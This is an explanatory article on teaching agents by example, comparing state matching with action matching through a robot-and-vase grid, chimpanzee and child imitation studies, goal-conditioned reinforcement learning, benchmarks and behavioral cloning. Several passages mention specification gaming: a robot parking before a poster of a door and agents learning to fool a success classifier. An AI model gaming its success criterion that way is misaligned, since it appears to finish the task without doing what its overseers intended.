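# Specifying behavior by example: matching world states versus matching action sequences

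## What can an example of good behavior show?

Specifying behavior by example means showing a machine an instance of what it should do instead of writing a rule. People do this when rules are hard to write. For example, nobody has a good formula for a folded shirt, but most people can photograph one or film themselves folding one. The photograph shows a state that the machine should bring about by any means it can find, while the film shows motions that it can learn to copy. *State matching* trains an agent (a machine or program that acts) to bring about states that resemble those shown. *Action matching* trains it to act as the demonstrator did in the same state.

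Much of the research on learning from examples is called imitation learning. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define it broadly as an agent's attempt to acquire the behavior of one or more experts from data about that behavior. They also point out that the idea is ambiguous, because some tasks require following the exact path, while others only require reaching a similar result. A person who supplies an example often hasn't decided which applies, and the example alone doesn't settle it.

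### A robot, a door and a vase

In a toy example, a robot has to get from the west wall of a room to a door in the east wall. The floor is a grid of squares, five from west to east and three from south to north. The robot starts on the middle square of the west column, the door opens off the middle square of the east column, and a vase stands on the square halfway between them. The shortest route goes through the vase.

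A *state* describes the world, or the part of it that the designers record, at one moment. Here it consists of the robot's column, its row, and whether the vase is whole or broken. The robot starts in state (1, 2, whole). With fifteen squares and two possible conditions of the vase, there are thirty combinations, but one never occurs because the robot cannot stand on the vase's square while the vase is whole.

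An *action* is what the agent does at one step, in this case a move of one square north, south, east or west. The *dynamics* are the rule by which a state and an action lead to the next state. A move east from (1, 2, whole) leads to (2, 2, whole). Another move east leads to (3, 2, broken), and no action leads from broken back to whole. (Real wheels slip, so in practice the dynamics give probabilities of next states.)

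A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. The short trajectory is four moves east and ends in (5, 2, broken). Going around takes six moves, for example one north, four east and one south, and ends in (5, 2, whole). A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. Researchers write it π(a | s), the probability of action *a* in state *s*. A policy specifies more than a trajectory because it also gives actions for squares that the robot never visits on its usual route.

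*Reward* is a number that designers attach to states or actions, and training pushes the agent to maximize the total. Suppose they give 10 points for reaching the door and subtract 1 for each move. The short route earns 10 − 4 = 6 and the detour 10 − 6 = 4, so a well-trained robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. If they also subtract 5 for breakage, the short route earns only 1 and the robot goes around. But this only works if the designers thought of the vase. Examples are appealing largely because people hope a picture or a demonstration will convey that the vase should stay intact, even if nobody thought of it.

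### From a single picture to a full recording

The sparsest kind of example is a single end state, such as a picture of the robot at the door with the vase whole behind it. This *target state* specifies where the robot should be and, as long as the designers record the vase, what condition the vase should be in, but it doesn't specify the route. Eight different six-move routes end in (5, 2, whole), and so do any number of longer ones, including one where the robot first circles the room for an hour. If the designers record only column and row, the end state is (5, 2) whether the vase is whole or broken, so a robot that drives through the vase still matches the target. A picture can also specify too much. A real photograph might show that the lamp was on and the clock stood at ten past four, and a single photograph can't show whether those details are part of the goal.

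A set of success states can help show which features don't matter. Given twenty pictures of the robot at the door, some with the lamp on and some with it off, a learner can work out that the lamp doesn't matter. If a few pictures include a broken vase, it can conclude the same about the vase, rightly or wrongly. The set still doesn't specify the robot's route, or whether features that are the same in every picture are required. If the vase is whole in all twenty, that may be a requirement or just an accident of when somebody took the pictures.

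A sequence of states specifies the route and the order of events, but not the commands that produced the movement. For the detour, it also shows that the vase is whole at every step, which would matter if the robot could break the vase and replace it before the end. In the toy room, an observer can nearly always work out the commands, since a robot that is now one square further north must have moved north. This is harder with a real arm with seven joints, which can put its hand in the same place in many ways, and a learner with a different body may have no equivalent command. Learning from states alone is called state-only imitation, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count its rise among the most significant recent trends in the field.

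The fullest form, a sequence of states together with the actions, is a complete *demonstration*: a trajectory produced by someone whose behavior the agent should learn from. It pairs each state with what the demonstrator did there. The six-move detour yields six such pairs, which leaves 23 of the room's 29 possible states without any example of what to do. The reason for the detour is open too. The demonstrator may have gone north to spare the vase, or out of habit, or because the carpet is nicer on that side. If someone later moves the vase into the northern lane, a robot that repeats the moves will drive straight through it. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reason, in the form of a reward that would explain the behavior.)

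A more detailed example leaves the learner less freedom, some of which was useful. Suppose the demonstrator taps the wall twice before setting out, for no purpose. A picture of the robot at the door doesn't show the taps, but the full recording does, and a learner that copies it faithfully will tap too. Whether a learner should keep such steps is a practical question for engineers, but psychologists studied the underlying question first, in chimpanzees and small children.

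### The plastic tube

Psychologists call learning *emulation* when the observer tries to reproduce the result of an action, and *imitation* when the observer reproduces the form of the action. Emulation corresponds roughly to state matching, and imitation to action matching. Telling them apart is hard because a complete demonstration shows both the action and its result. Josep Call, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello found a way to separate them in an experiment published in 2005. They tested 50 chimpanzees at an American research center, most of them adult or nearly so, and 48 children of about two and a half at day-care centers in Leipzig.

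The object was a plastic tube with a cap on each end, which could be opened by removing the caps or breaking the tube in the middle. Some subjects saw a demonstrator open two tubes, by one method or the other. Others watched the demonstrator try and fail to open a tube that the experimenters had glued shut, so they saw the actions without the result. A third group saw only two tubes that were already open. The rest saw nothing. Each subject then got a tube of its own. The demonstrator was another chimpanzee for the chimpanzees and an adult human for the children.

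Most of the chimpanzees opened the tube, even those that had seen nothing. What they had seen affected *where* they opened it but had little effect on *how*. Chimpanzees that had found open tubes tended to open theirs in the same place, while those that had watched a failed attempt tended to try the part the demonstrator hadn't. Two of the ten that succeeded after a full demonstration used the demonstrator's action, as did one of the eight that succeeded after a failed one. The experimenters estimated that chimpanzees that had seen no action would match it about as often.

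The children did nearly the reverse, opening the tube more often if they had seen the actions, successful or not, than if they hadn't. Seeing an open tube on the floor helped them little, even though it showed that such tubes open. The adult had also added an unnecessary flourish, either twisting the cap with big wrist movements or bending the tube upward with both thumbs. Of the 15 children in the demonstration groups who either bent or twisted their tube, 14 (93%) made the movement they had seen. This figure excludes seven children who did something else. With them included, 64% matched the adult's action, compared with 33% of children who had seen no actions, a difference that falls a little short of statistical significance (p = 0.075).

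The design is clever, but its comparison between species is rougher than its comparison between conditions. Adult chimpanzees found the tube so easy that a demonstration could teach them little, and the toddlers didn't like breaking things (only one snapped the tube in the middle). Another problem is that a child who twists the cap may be copying the cap's movement, which is a change of state, rather than the hand's. The experimenters replied that children copied the movement even when the tube was glued and the movement achieved nothing.

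### The puzzle box

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) asked whether a learner drops a useless action once it can see that the action is useless. They tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at Scottish nurseries. They used a box with one hole in the top and another in the front. The demonstrator first removed a bolt from the top and pushed a stick into the hole there, where it hit a barrier and had no effect. Then the demonstrator opened a door at the front, pushed the stick in and pulled out a reward. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear so that subjects could see the stick hit the barrier. Every subject worked with both boxes, half starting with the opaque one and half with the clear one, and saw three demonstrations before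 the first attempt.

The measure was the share of all stick insertions that went into the useless top hole. These are the medians:

| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't tell what it did, and mostly gave it up when they could. Those that began with the clear box kept ignoring the top hole after the switch to the opaque one, as though they already knew how the box worked. Horner and Whiten tested separately whether the chimpanzees had the knowledge this would take, and found that they usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that could not, including when a transparent barrier was in the way. The demonstrated method still influenced the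 chimpanzees. The front door could be lifted or slid, and those that had seen it lifted were much more likely to lift it.

The children kept poking the stick into the top hole whichever box they had. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, so in the main study the experimenter told each child to do whatever was needed to get the sticker and then left the room, but this made no difference. Psychologists now call this *overimitation*, which means faithfully copying actions that don't help cause the result, even though the learner has enough information to see that they don't. Horner and Whiten thought that children might attend more to actions than to results, and might assume that a step an adult performs three times is deliberate.

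The chimpanzees' strategy would do badly in the room with the vase, even though they look like the better learners on the puzzle box. Going around the vase isn't needed to reach the door, so a learner that copies only the steps the goal requires will leave out the detour. The children keep steps whose purpose they can't see, so a learner with their habit would copy the pointless taps on the wall but would also go around the vase.

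### How firm is the contrast between the species?

People overimitate outside the laboratory too. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had an accomplice posing as a visitor open it, adding useless steps. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied every useless step, without knowing they were in an experiment. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports that such copying begins between 18 months and three years of age and increases into adulthood.

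Overimitation does vary with upbringing, however. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, tested two neighboring peoples in the Central African Republic with a transparent puzzle box. Among the children who got the reward out, 60% of the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers, emulated rather than copying the useless steps. Only 15% of the Ngandu, who farm, emulated, and none of the Western children of similar age in the comparison did. The samples are small, with about twenty children from each people seeing a demonstration, but a gap of that size is hard to explain if overimitation is a fixed human trait. Aka adults mostly copied the useless steps.

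In *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality*, a review critical of sharp distinctions between apes and people, Sauciuc and Persson (2023) suggest why. Aka adults rarely tell anyone, including children, what to do, and the tools Aka children see have obvious uses. Ngandu families expect deference to elders. Sauciuc and Persson also cite experiments in which Western children overimitated less once the experimenter had left the room or declared the session over, which is hard to reconcile with what Horner and Whiten saw. Differences in procedure may account for some of this. According to *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, researchers in the field use such varied tasks and ways of coding behavior that their findings are hard to combine. People can also learn well from results alone. In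 other experiments Sauciuc and Persson cite, participants learned the design of paper airplanes and spaghetti towers from the finished products of earlier groups.

The argument about apes is more heated. Sauciuc and Persson list cases of apes copying bodily movements, including chimpanzees trained to repeat a human's actions on command. *The method of exclusion (still) cannot identify specific mechanisms of cultural inheritance* argues instead that such training may itself create the ability, and that well-controlled experiments have yet to show untrained apes copying a form of behavior they could not have come up with on their own. The only claim of widespread untrained imitation comes from a team led by Persson, which observed five zoo chimpanzees and their visitors. *Evaluating the influence of action- and subject-specific factors on chimpanzee action copying* disputes that claim and suggests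 there were confounds in the method.

Chimpanzees pick up pointless habits from each other. In one sanctuary group of eight, five chimpanzees began putting grass or sticks in their ears within weeks, and six put them in their rectums, according to Durham University's *Chimpanzees adopt social fads even when they serve no purpose, study finds* (2025). The underlying study, van Leeuwen et al. (2025), found the habits almost entirely absent from seven other groups, 136 animals in all, and its analysis of who associated with whom pointed strongly to social transmission. This falls short of overimitation, which means keeping a useless step inside a task that has a goal. Even Sauciuc and Persson accept that nobody has shown apes doing that.

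The species still differ, but less than "apes copy results and children copy actions" suggests. Chimpanzees copy the demonstrated actions when they can't see how a thing works, and some children ignore useless actions when they can see how it works. What a learner takes from an example depends a good deal on what it already knows about the dynamics and on whether it assumes the demonstrator had reasons for those actions.

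### What a choice between them has to settle

The designer of a machine has to make this choice on purpose. Three questions decide it, and the room with the vase illustrates all of them. The first is generalization, or whether what the robot learned still works after someone moves the vase or puts the same software into a robot with legs. The second is *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the stated criterion without doing what was meant. If trainers compare the robot's camera image with a picture of the door, the robot could meet that criterion by parking in front of a poster of a door. The third is *side effects*, changes to the world that the task did not call for, such as a broken vase that nobody mentioned. No designer can list everything that ought to stay as it is, a difficulty related to what logicians call the frame problem, and the two kinds of example treat the unlisted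 things quite differently.

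## How is an agent trained to reach states it has been shown?

Suppose the robot in the room with the vase has learned to reach the door, and then someone wants it at the window. To avoid starting again for each new goal, researchers usually train a single policy that takes the goal as a second input, alongside the current state. They write it π(a | s, g), where *g* is the goal, and call the method *goal-conditioned reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning means learning from reward by trial and error.

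The reward can be very simple because the target defines success. A common choice is −1 for each step that doesn't reach the target and 0 for a step that does. An agent that maximizes its total reward will then reach the target in as few steps as it can, and nobody has to write a separate reward for each target.

This reward is hard to learn from because it is *sparse*: it is the same everywhere except at the target, which an untrained agent hardly ever reaches. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a row of *n* bits. Each action flips one bit, and the target is a random pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that flips bits at random will almost never get a reward other than −1. The standard learning algorithm they tried failed beyond 13 bits.

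Real-valued sensors make this worse. Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) point out in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* that a robot almost never gets exactly the same sensor reading twice, so an exact match with the target almost never happens. Designers usually accept a close match instead. For example, Goikoetxea and Palacián (2026) count a simulated drone in *GCIMOPT* as having arrived if it is within 5 centimeters of the target position, nearly level and nearly still.

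### Treating a miss as a hit

Andrychowicz and colleagues solved this with *hindsight relabeling*, which treats whatever state the agent reached as if it had been the target. They compare it to a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net. The player can still learn from the miss, because the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

In the toy room, suppose the trainers send the robot to the door and it ends up at (3, 3), the square north of the vase. The computer stores each step of the attempt with the door as the target and a reward of −1. It then stores the same steps with (3, 3) as the target and recalculates the rewards, so the last step now earns 0. The second copy is a valid example of how to get to (3, 3). After enough attempts, the robot has examples for most of the room, including squares near the door, and the policy can start to generalize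 from those to the door.

Relabeling is valid because the target affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. A move east from (1, 3) leads to (2, 3) whatever the robot was trying to reach. Relabeling requires an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn from experience produced by a different policy. With relabeling, the algorithm that had failed beyond 13 bits easily solved the 50-bit problem.

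Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. Each goal specified only the object's position, within a tolerance. An all-or-nothing reward for reaching the goal worked better than one that gave partial credit for getting close. The policies also worked on a physical arm without further training.

However, relabeling can't teach an agent about states it never reaches. At first, the arm learned to lift the box only if half the attempts started with the box already in the gripper. The researchers later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. Ding and colleagues describe grasping an object and getting through a narrow opening as bottlenecks of this kind, and used 20 demonstrations to get their agents past them.

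### Copying whatever led there

Relabeling also allows a simpler method that needs no reward at all. Take any recording, pick a step in it, and pick a state that occurs later in the same recording. Then train the policy to take the recorded action when that later state is the target. This is *goal-conditioned cloning*, and its loss is

L = −E[log π(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ)]

where *k* is the number of steps from the chosen step to the later state and E is the average over the recordings. If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.5, the loss for that step is 0.69. At a probability of 0.05 it is 3.0. The person using the trained policy specifies a state, but the training matches actions, so the method borrows from both kinds of example.

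The recordings don't have to show anyone doing the task. *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (Dinyari, Sermanet and Lynch, 2020) used 32 minutes of a person playing with a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, some buttons and a block. A goal-conditioned policy trained on this play succeeded in 65.6% of attempts at 18 tasks that nobody had specified in advance. The researchers then trained a second policy to play like the person, let it play for ten hours, and added the results to the data. Training on the combined data raised the success rate to 74.6%. Adding random movements instead made the policy worse, since such movements rarely open a drawer.

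Cloning copies the recorded actions even if they are inefficient. If the robot circles the room for an hour on its way to the door, relabeling turns that hour into examples of how to reach the door. Ding and colleagues therefore assume that their demonstrators took roughly the fastest route. Goikoetxea and Palacián avoid the problem by cloning near-optimal trajectories calculated by a computer.

Goal-conditioned cloning has a deeper limitation when the route to the target is split between two recordings. In the toy room, suppose recording A goes from the start to (3, 3), and recording B goes from (3, 3) to the door. Together they show a full route from the start to the door. But goal-conditioned cloning always takes its target from the same recording as its action, so its training examples never pair the start with the door. The policy may still reach the door from the start, but the training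 doesn't ensure that it will.

Value-based methods can join the two. They learn a function Q(s, a, g), the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then heads for *g*. The learning rule is

Q(s, a, g) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g)]

where *r* is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ (a number slightly below 1) makes later rewards count for less. From recording B, the learner finds out that the door is three moves from (3, 3). It can then take the steps of recording A with the door as the target, even though A never got there. The square before (3, 3) must be four moves from the door, the one before that five, and the start six. Researchers call this *stitching*.

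Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, prove the point about cloning with a five-state example. Even infinite data may never contain some pairs of state and target in the same trajectory, so the usual guarantees of supervised learning don't cover those pairs. They then tested two popular cloning methods in mazes where each recording stayed within one region and the targets lay in another, and both methods struggled. Ten times as much data barely helped one method, and a larger network didn't help it at all. Earlier work had reported excellent results for cloning in similar mazes, but they found that most of the test pairs in those mazes had been in the training data.

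They also propose a partial fix, which is to find a state in another recording that is close to the original target and use a later state from that recording as the new target. This made cloning up to 2.5 times as successful, but it needs a sensible measure of how close two states are, which is hard to get for images.

### Telling likely futures from random ones

*Contrastive* methods replace the learning rule for Q with a classification problem. In Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a network looks at a state, an action and a candidate future state. Half the candidates really did follow in the same trajectory, usually soon after but sometimes much later. The others are states picked at random from the data. The network learns a score *f* that is high for real futures and low for random ones, by maximizing

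log σ(f(s, a, real future)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, random state)))

where σ squeezes any score into a probability between 0 and 1.

Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best possible score is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the candidate is to follow this action, divided by how common it is in general. Suppose the door makes up 2% of randomly drawn states. If it makes up 10% of the futures after one action and 1% after another, the scores are log 5 ≈ 1.6 and log 0.5 ≈ −0.7, so the agent takes the first action. The ratio also equals Q (for a reward based on the chance of reaching the target at the next step) divided by a number that depends only on the target. The agent can ignore that number when choosing because it is the same for every action.

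The score describes how likely a future state is under the policies that collected the data, not under the best policy. Because each real future comes from the same trajectory as the action, the method has no explicit step for stitching trajectories together. In Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, it still reached targets more often than earlier methods did, including targets given as images.

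### Learning from a set of successes

All of these methods aim at one target at a time. A set of success states, such as twenty pictures of the robot at the door, defines the task more loosely. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, introduced a method for learning from such a set, called *Recursive Classification of Examples* (RCE). It trains a classifier C(s, a) that estimates whether the agent is on its way to success, and the policy learns to choose actions for which C is high. Training maximizes the sum of three terms:

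- (1 − γ) · log C(s, a), averaged over the success examples
- γw · log C(s, a), averaged over steps from the agent's experience
- log(1 − C(s, a)), averaged over the same steps

The term for success examples pushes C toward 1 on them, and the term with 1 − C pushes it toward 0 on everything the agent has experienced. With only those two terms, the classifier would just learn to recognize a finished task. The term with *w* makes C also depend on the next state. Here *w* is the classifier's odds of success at that state, C/(1 − C), averaged over the actions the policy might take there. The higher these odds are, the harder the term pushes C up for the present state.

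The two terms for experienced steps add up to ordinary classifier training with a target value of γw/(1 + γw) and a weight of 1 + γw. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.2 at the next state, and γ is 0.9. Then

w = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25
γw = 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225
target = 0.225 / 1.225 ≈ 0.184

This update moves C for the present state and action toward 0.184, raising it if it is currently 0.10 and lowering it if it is 0.30. An output of 0.184 corresponds to odds of 0.225, which is nine tenths of the odds at the next state. One step further back, the target odds are nine tenths of 0.225. This spreads information about success backward from the examples to states that look nothing like them. Because of how the terms are weighted, the odds, rather than C itself, estimate the chance of later success, with distant successes counting for less.

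RCE assumes that the person who collected the success examples visited states about as often as they occur in the agent's data. It needs this assumption because a state may be common among the examples either because it solves the task well or just because the person went there a lot. The RCE paper gives the example of a person who tidies things onto shelves at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. RCE would then rate high shelves as more satisfactory, although they may be much harder for the robot to reach. A worst-case version of the objective avoids the assumption by favoring policies that reach many of the success examples, not only the easiest.

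For each of seven simulated manipulation tasks, agents in the experiments got 200 success states, such as views of an open drawer, but no rewards or demonstrations. RCE beat every method in the comparison, including VICE, which trains a success classifier and uses its output as a reward, so an agent can learn to fool the classifier. The other methods made no progress on some tasks, such as picking up a hammer and driving in a nail.

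RCE also learned from images to reach for a red object whose size changed with every attempt. The robot couldn't change the object's size, so it couldn't reproduce the success images exactly and had to generalize. RCE failed on harder image tasks. It also failed when given full expert trajectories instead of success states, which makes sense, since it would then treat every state along the way as a success.

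### Which parts of the picture count?

A single image contains no such hint about what can vary. An agent that tries to match everything in it, including the lighting, the pose of the robot's arm and a coffee mug left on the table, may waste effort positioning its elbow, or may move the mug. The same problem occurs when the goal is a full description of the state instead of an image. That description may include the angle and speed of every joint, and ordinary hindsight relabeling treats all of those numbers as part of the target.

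*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) lets the user choose which state variables count. The policy gets the target *g* and a *query* *q*, a list with a 1 for each variable that counts and a 0 for each that doesn't. The agent succeeds if the average squared difference between the state and the target, over the variables that count, is within a tolerance. Suppose the state consists of a cube's two coordinates, the gripper opening and the angle of the arm, and the query is (1, 1, 0, 0). If the cube is off by 1 centimeter in one direction and 2 in the other, the average is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. With a tolerance of 4, the agent succeeds regardless of the gripper opening and the arm's angle.

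An agent that has reached a state has also reached every set of states that contains it, so relabeling works as before, except that each reached state is now paired with a randomly chosen query. Across five simulated manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms, average success rose from 24.5% to 55.0%. Algorithms trained from the start on only the variables the test scored achieved 60.6%, but they would need retraining for a different kind of target. On a one-cube task, goal-conditioned cloning improved from 21% to 65%.

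In mazes where the state contained little besides position, the queries made almost no difference, as one would expect. In a maze with a four-legged walking robot, one value-based method fell from 82% to 54%, so training on many kinds of query at once makes at least some learners perform worse. The experiments also used lists of variables in simulation, not real robots or camera images, which have no entry for "mug" that a user could set to 0.

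The query also requires someone to know what matters. In the toy room, someone has to think of setting the vase to 1.

### Why distant targets are harder

When a target may be many steps away, errors in Q accumulate and a single action makes less difference to the outcome. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) points out that a distant target may also contain hardly any information about what to do now.

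In the toy room, a demonstrator might go around the vase on the north side half the time and on the south side the other half. If the robot is one square north of the start after one move, we know the first move was north, which is one bit of information. Knowing only that it was at the door after six moves gives us no information about the first move, because both routes end there. So when a policy is cloned from these recordings with the door as the target, the target doesn't help it predict which way to turn.

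The paper proves that if the demonstrator's actions depend only on the current state, the *mutual information* between an action and a later state (how much we can learn about one from the other, given the current state) never increases as the later state gets further away. It falls whenever routes that began with different actions merge. For example, if a robot has to put three objects in their places one by one, up to six different orders lead to the same final arrangement.

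A second result limits how much the trained policy can differ from one that ignores the target. The average squared difference between them is at most the mutual information plus a term for how much Q varies between actions. Cloning doesn't use Q, so only the mutual information remains in the bound, and as it approaches zero, the cloned policy approaches one that ignores the target.

The researchers trained policies on targets at various distances, then gave every policy the same test, in which a perfect planner supplied one nearby target after another. Cloned policies were much worse at reaching these nearby targets when they had been trained on more distant ones. The drop was smaller for policies that also learned from Q. The policies trained on distant targets also responded less to small changes in the target and more to small changes in the current state. This sensitivity is a local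 measure and doesn't estimate the mutual information, so it is plausible but not proved that the theorem explains the worse performance.

Zhou, Dong and Kao tested a remedy based on this idea. They trained a teacher policy on nearby targets only, then trained the main policy to respond to changes in the state the way the teacher does. Success on a simulated task with three cubes rose from 4% to 30%, which is further evidence for the idea.

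### How well does it work now?

Much of this work uses the same set of tests, *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which has eight types of simulated environment and 85 datasets. The agent learns from fixed recordings without rewards, then has to reach targets chosen for the test. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) lists stitching, handling long tasks and reaching unfamiliar targets among the abilities tested. One environment is a robotic version of the puzzle Lights Out, where pressing a button also switches its neighbors.

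These are success rates from Zhou, Dong and Kao for selected tests and methods. The hierarchical method generates its own intermediate targets, and the last column is the method with the short-distance teacher.

| Test | Cloning | Value-based (GCIQL) | Contrastive | Hierarchical (HIQL) | With teacher (S²AW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze, four-legged robot | 0% | 0% | 16% | 65% | 87% |
| Giant maze, humanoid robot | 0% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 39% |
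| One cube | 6% | 68% | 19% | 44% | 86% |
| Three cubes | 1% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 30% |
| Four cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Button puzzle, 3 × 3 | 2% | 95% | 3% | 12% | 15% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 4 | 0% | 26% | 0% | 7% | 41% |

Plain cloning does badly on all of these tests, and value-based learning alone also does badly on the giant mazes. The newest method is well ahead on most of the tests but gets only 15% on the small puzzle, where a simpler method gets 95%. None of these methods can reliably arrange four cubes.

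Cloning's inability to stitch may not fully explain its scores. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), plain cloning reaches 25% of the targets in a large maze, but cloning with a *flow* policy reaches 71%. A flow policy is a type of network that can represent several distinct good actions without averaging them. The best of the other eleven methods reaches 50%. Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. A distance-learning method called QRL scores 7% in that maze and 86% in the large maze that Zhou, Dong and Kao report, presumably because the data or the implementation differs.

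In *Act2Goal*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a real robot a picture of the finished task, and a video-generating network fills in the images between the current view and that picture. These images are close together in time at first and further apart later, so the arm's controller always has a nearby target. They trained the system by cloning demonstrations.

The robot then keeps learning while it works, using hindsight relabeling. After each short burst of movement, it stores what it did and treats the final view as the target. It gets no reward, and a person steps in only to reset the scene when necessary. On difficult tasks unlike those in its training, its success rate rose from 30% to 90% within minutes.

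A picture of the finished task often doesn't exist yet, so a common approach is to have an image editor make one from the current view and a written instruction. Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, tested what makes such a picture useful. In simulation, the robot's success correlated at about 0.9 with whether the picture showed the right object in the right final state, and at about zero with photorealism. Image editors also tend to make unrequested changes, which mislead the robot.

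On chains of five tasks, pictures from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image led to success 4.4% of the time. Pictures from a smaller model led to success 30.9% of the time. Chatterjee and colleagues had trained that model to mark where the object is and where it should go before drawing anything. On a second simulated benchmark, which had only single tasks, Gemini's pictures worked best.

Another option is to discard most of the image. The system in *Predicted Futures Are Not Enough* (2026) predicts how the scene will develop but gives the arm's controller only the object's final position and orientation as a goal, so the controller doesn't have to match the lighting or the arm's elbow angle. Without further training, the system stacked cubes with a Franka robot arm in 73% of attempts, and in 67% when there were distracting objects on the table.

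## How is an agent trained to copy demonstrated actions, and why does the copy drift?

Goal-conditioned cloning copies recorded actions as a way of reaching a target. *Behavioral cloning* drops the target, so copying is the whole job. A network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the current state alone, which is ordinary supervised learning. The usual loss is the same as for goal-conditioned cloning, but without the target:

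L = −E[log π(a | s)]

This is called *log loss*. Developers also use it to fine-tune language models on demonstrations, with the next piece of text as the action. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, designers often minimize the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions instead.

In the toy room, the demonstrated detour gives six pairs: north from (1, 2), east from (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (4, 3), and south from (5, 3). Suppose the trained policy gives each recorded action a probability of 0.9. The log loss is 0.105 per pair, or 0.63 for all six. If every move works as intended, the robot repeats the whole detour with probability 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, which is also e^(−0.63). Minimizing log loss therefore makes the complete demonstrations as probable as possible.

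### How one mistake leads to the next

Suppose the robot is on (2, 3) and wrongly moves south, to (2, 2). The demonstrator never stood there, so the policy's action depends on what it learned from other squares. In four of the six examples, including the one from the square next to (2, 2), the demonstrator goes east. If the robot goes east, it breaks the vase.

Supervised learning normally assumes that the examples a model sees in training and in use come from the same source. This is true of a program that labels photographs, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next one. But a policy's mistake changes the next state, possibly to one that no demonstration covers, where another mistake is more likely. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

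An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of the states the demonstrator visits has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of making at least one mistake in a 100-step task. If it could recover immediately, this would hardly matter, since it would average one mistake per run. In the worst case, it never recovers, so it loses the step where it makes its first mistake and all the remaining ones. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the calculation for this case. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), where ε is the error rate. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the agent loses 37 steps on average.

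The effect of length is easier to see with a lower error rate. At 0.1%, the agent loses an average of 4.9 steps out of 100, but 18.8 out of 200. Doubling the length of the task makes the loss nearly four times as large. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the total cost of a run, π is the learned policy, π* is the demonstrator's, T is the number of steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. An agent that can recover from its mistakes will do better than this upper bound.

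### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

More demonstrations may not help, because a skilled demonstrator rarely gets into trouble and so rarely shows how to get out of it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) that collects the missing examples:

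1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and go back to step 2.

In the toy room, the robot strays to (2, 2), the demonstrator says "north", and the next policy trains on that example. The states are *on-policy data*, meaning they come from the policy being trained, while the actions come from the demonstrator.

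Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the steering for the policy to copy. With plain cloning, the kart kept falling off, and extra laps of demonstration made no difference because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds of about one lap each, and after 15 rounds it never did. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one. With DAgger, the policy reached such spots during training, the planner labeled them with the action to take, and the policy learned to get free.

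The guarantee for DAgger is roughly J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε, where ε is now the error rate on states that the learner reaches. The number *u* is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over right afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. DAgger can teach the robot this kind of recovery, such as getting back to its lane. If a mistake is irreversible, such as breaking a vase, the demonstrator has no recovery to teach, so *u* can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

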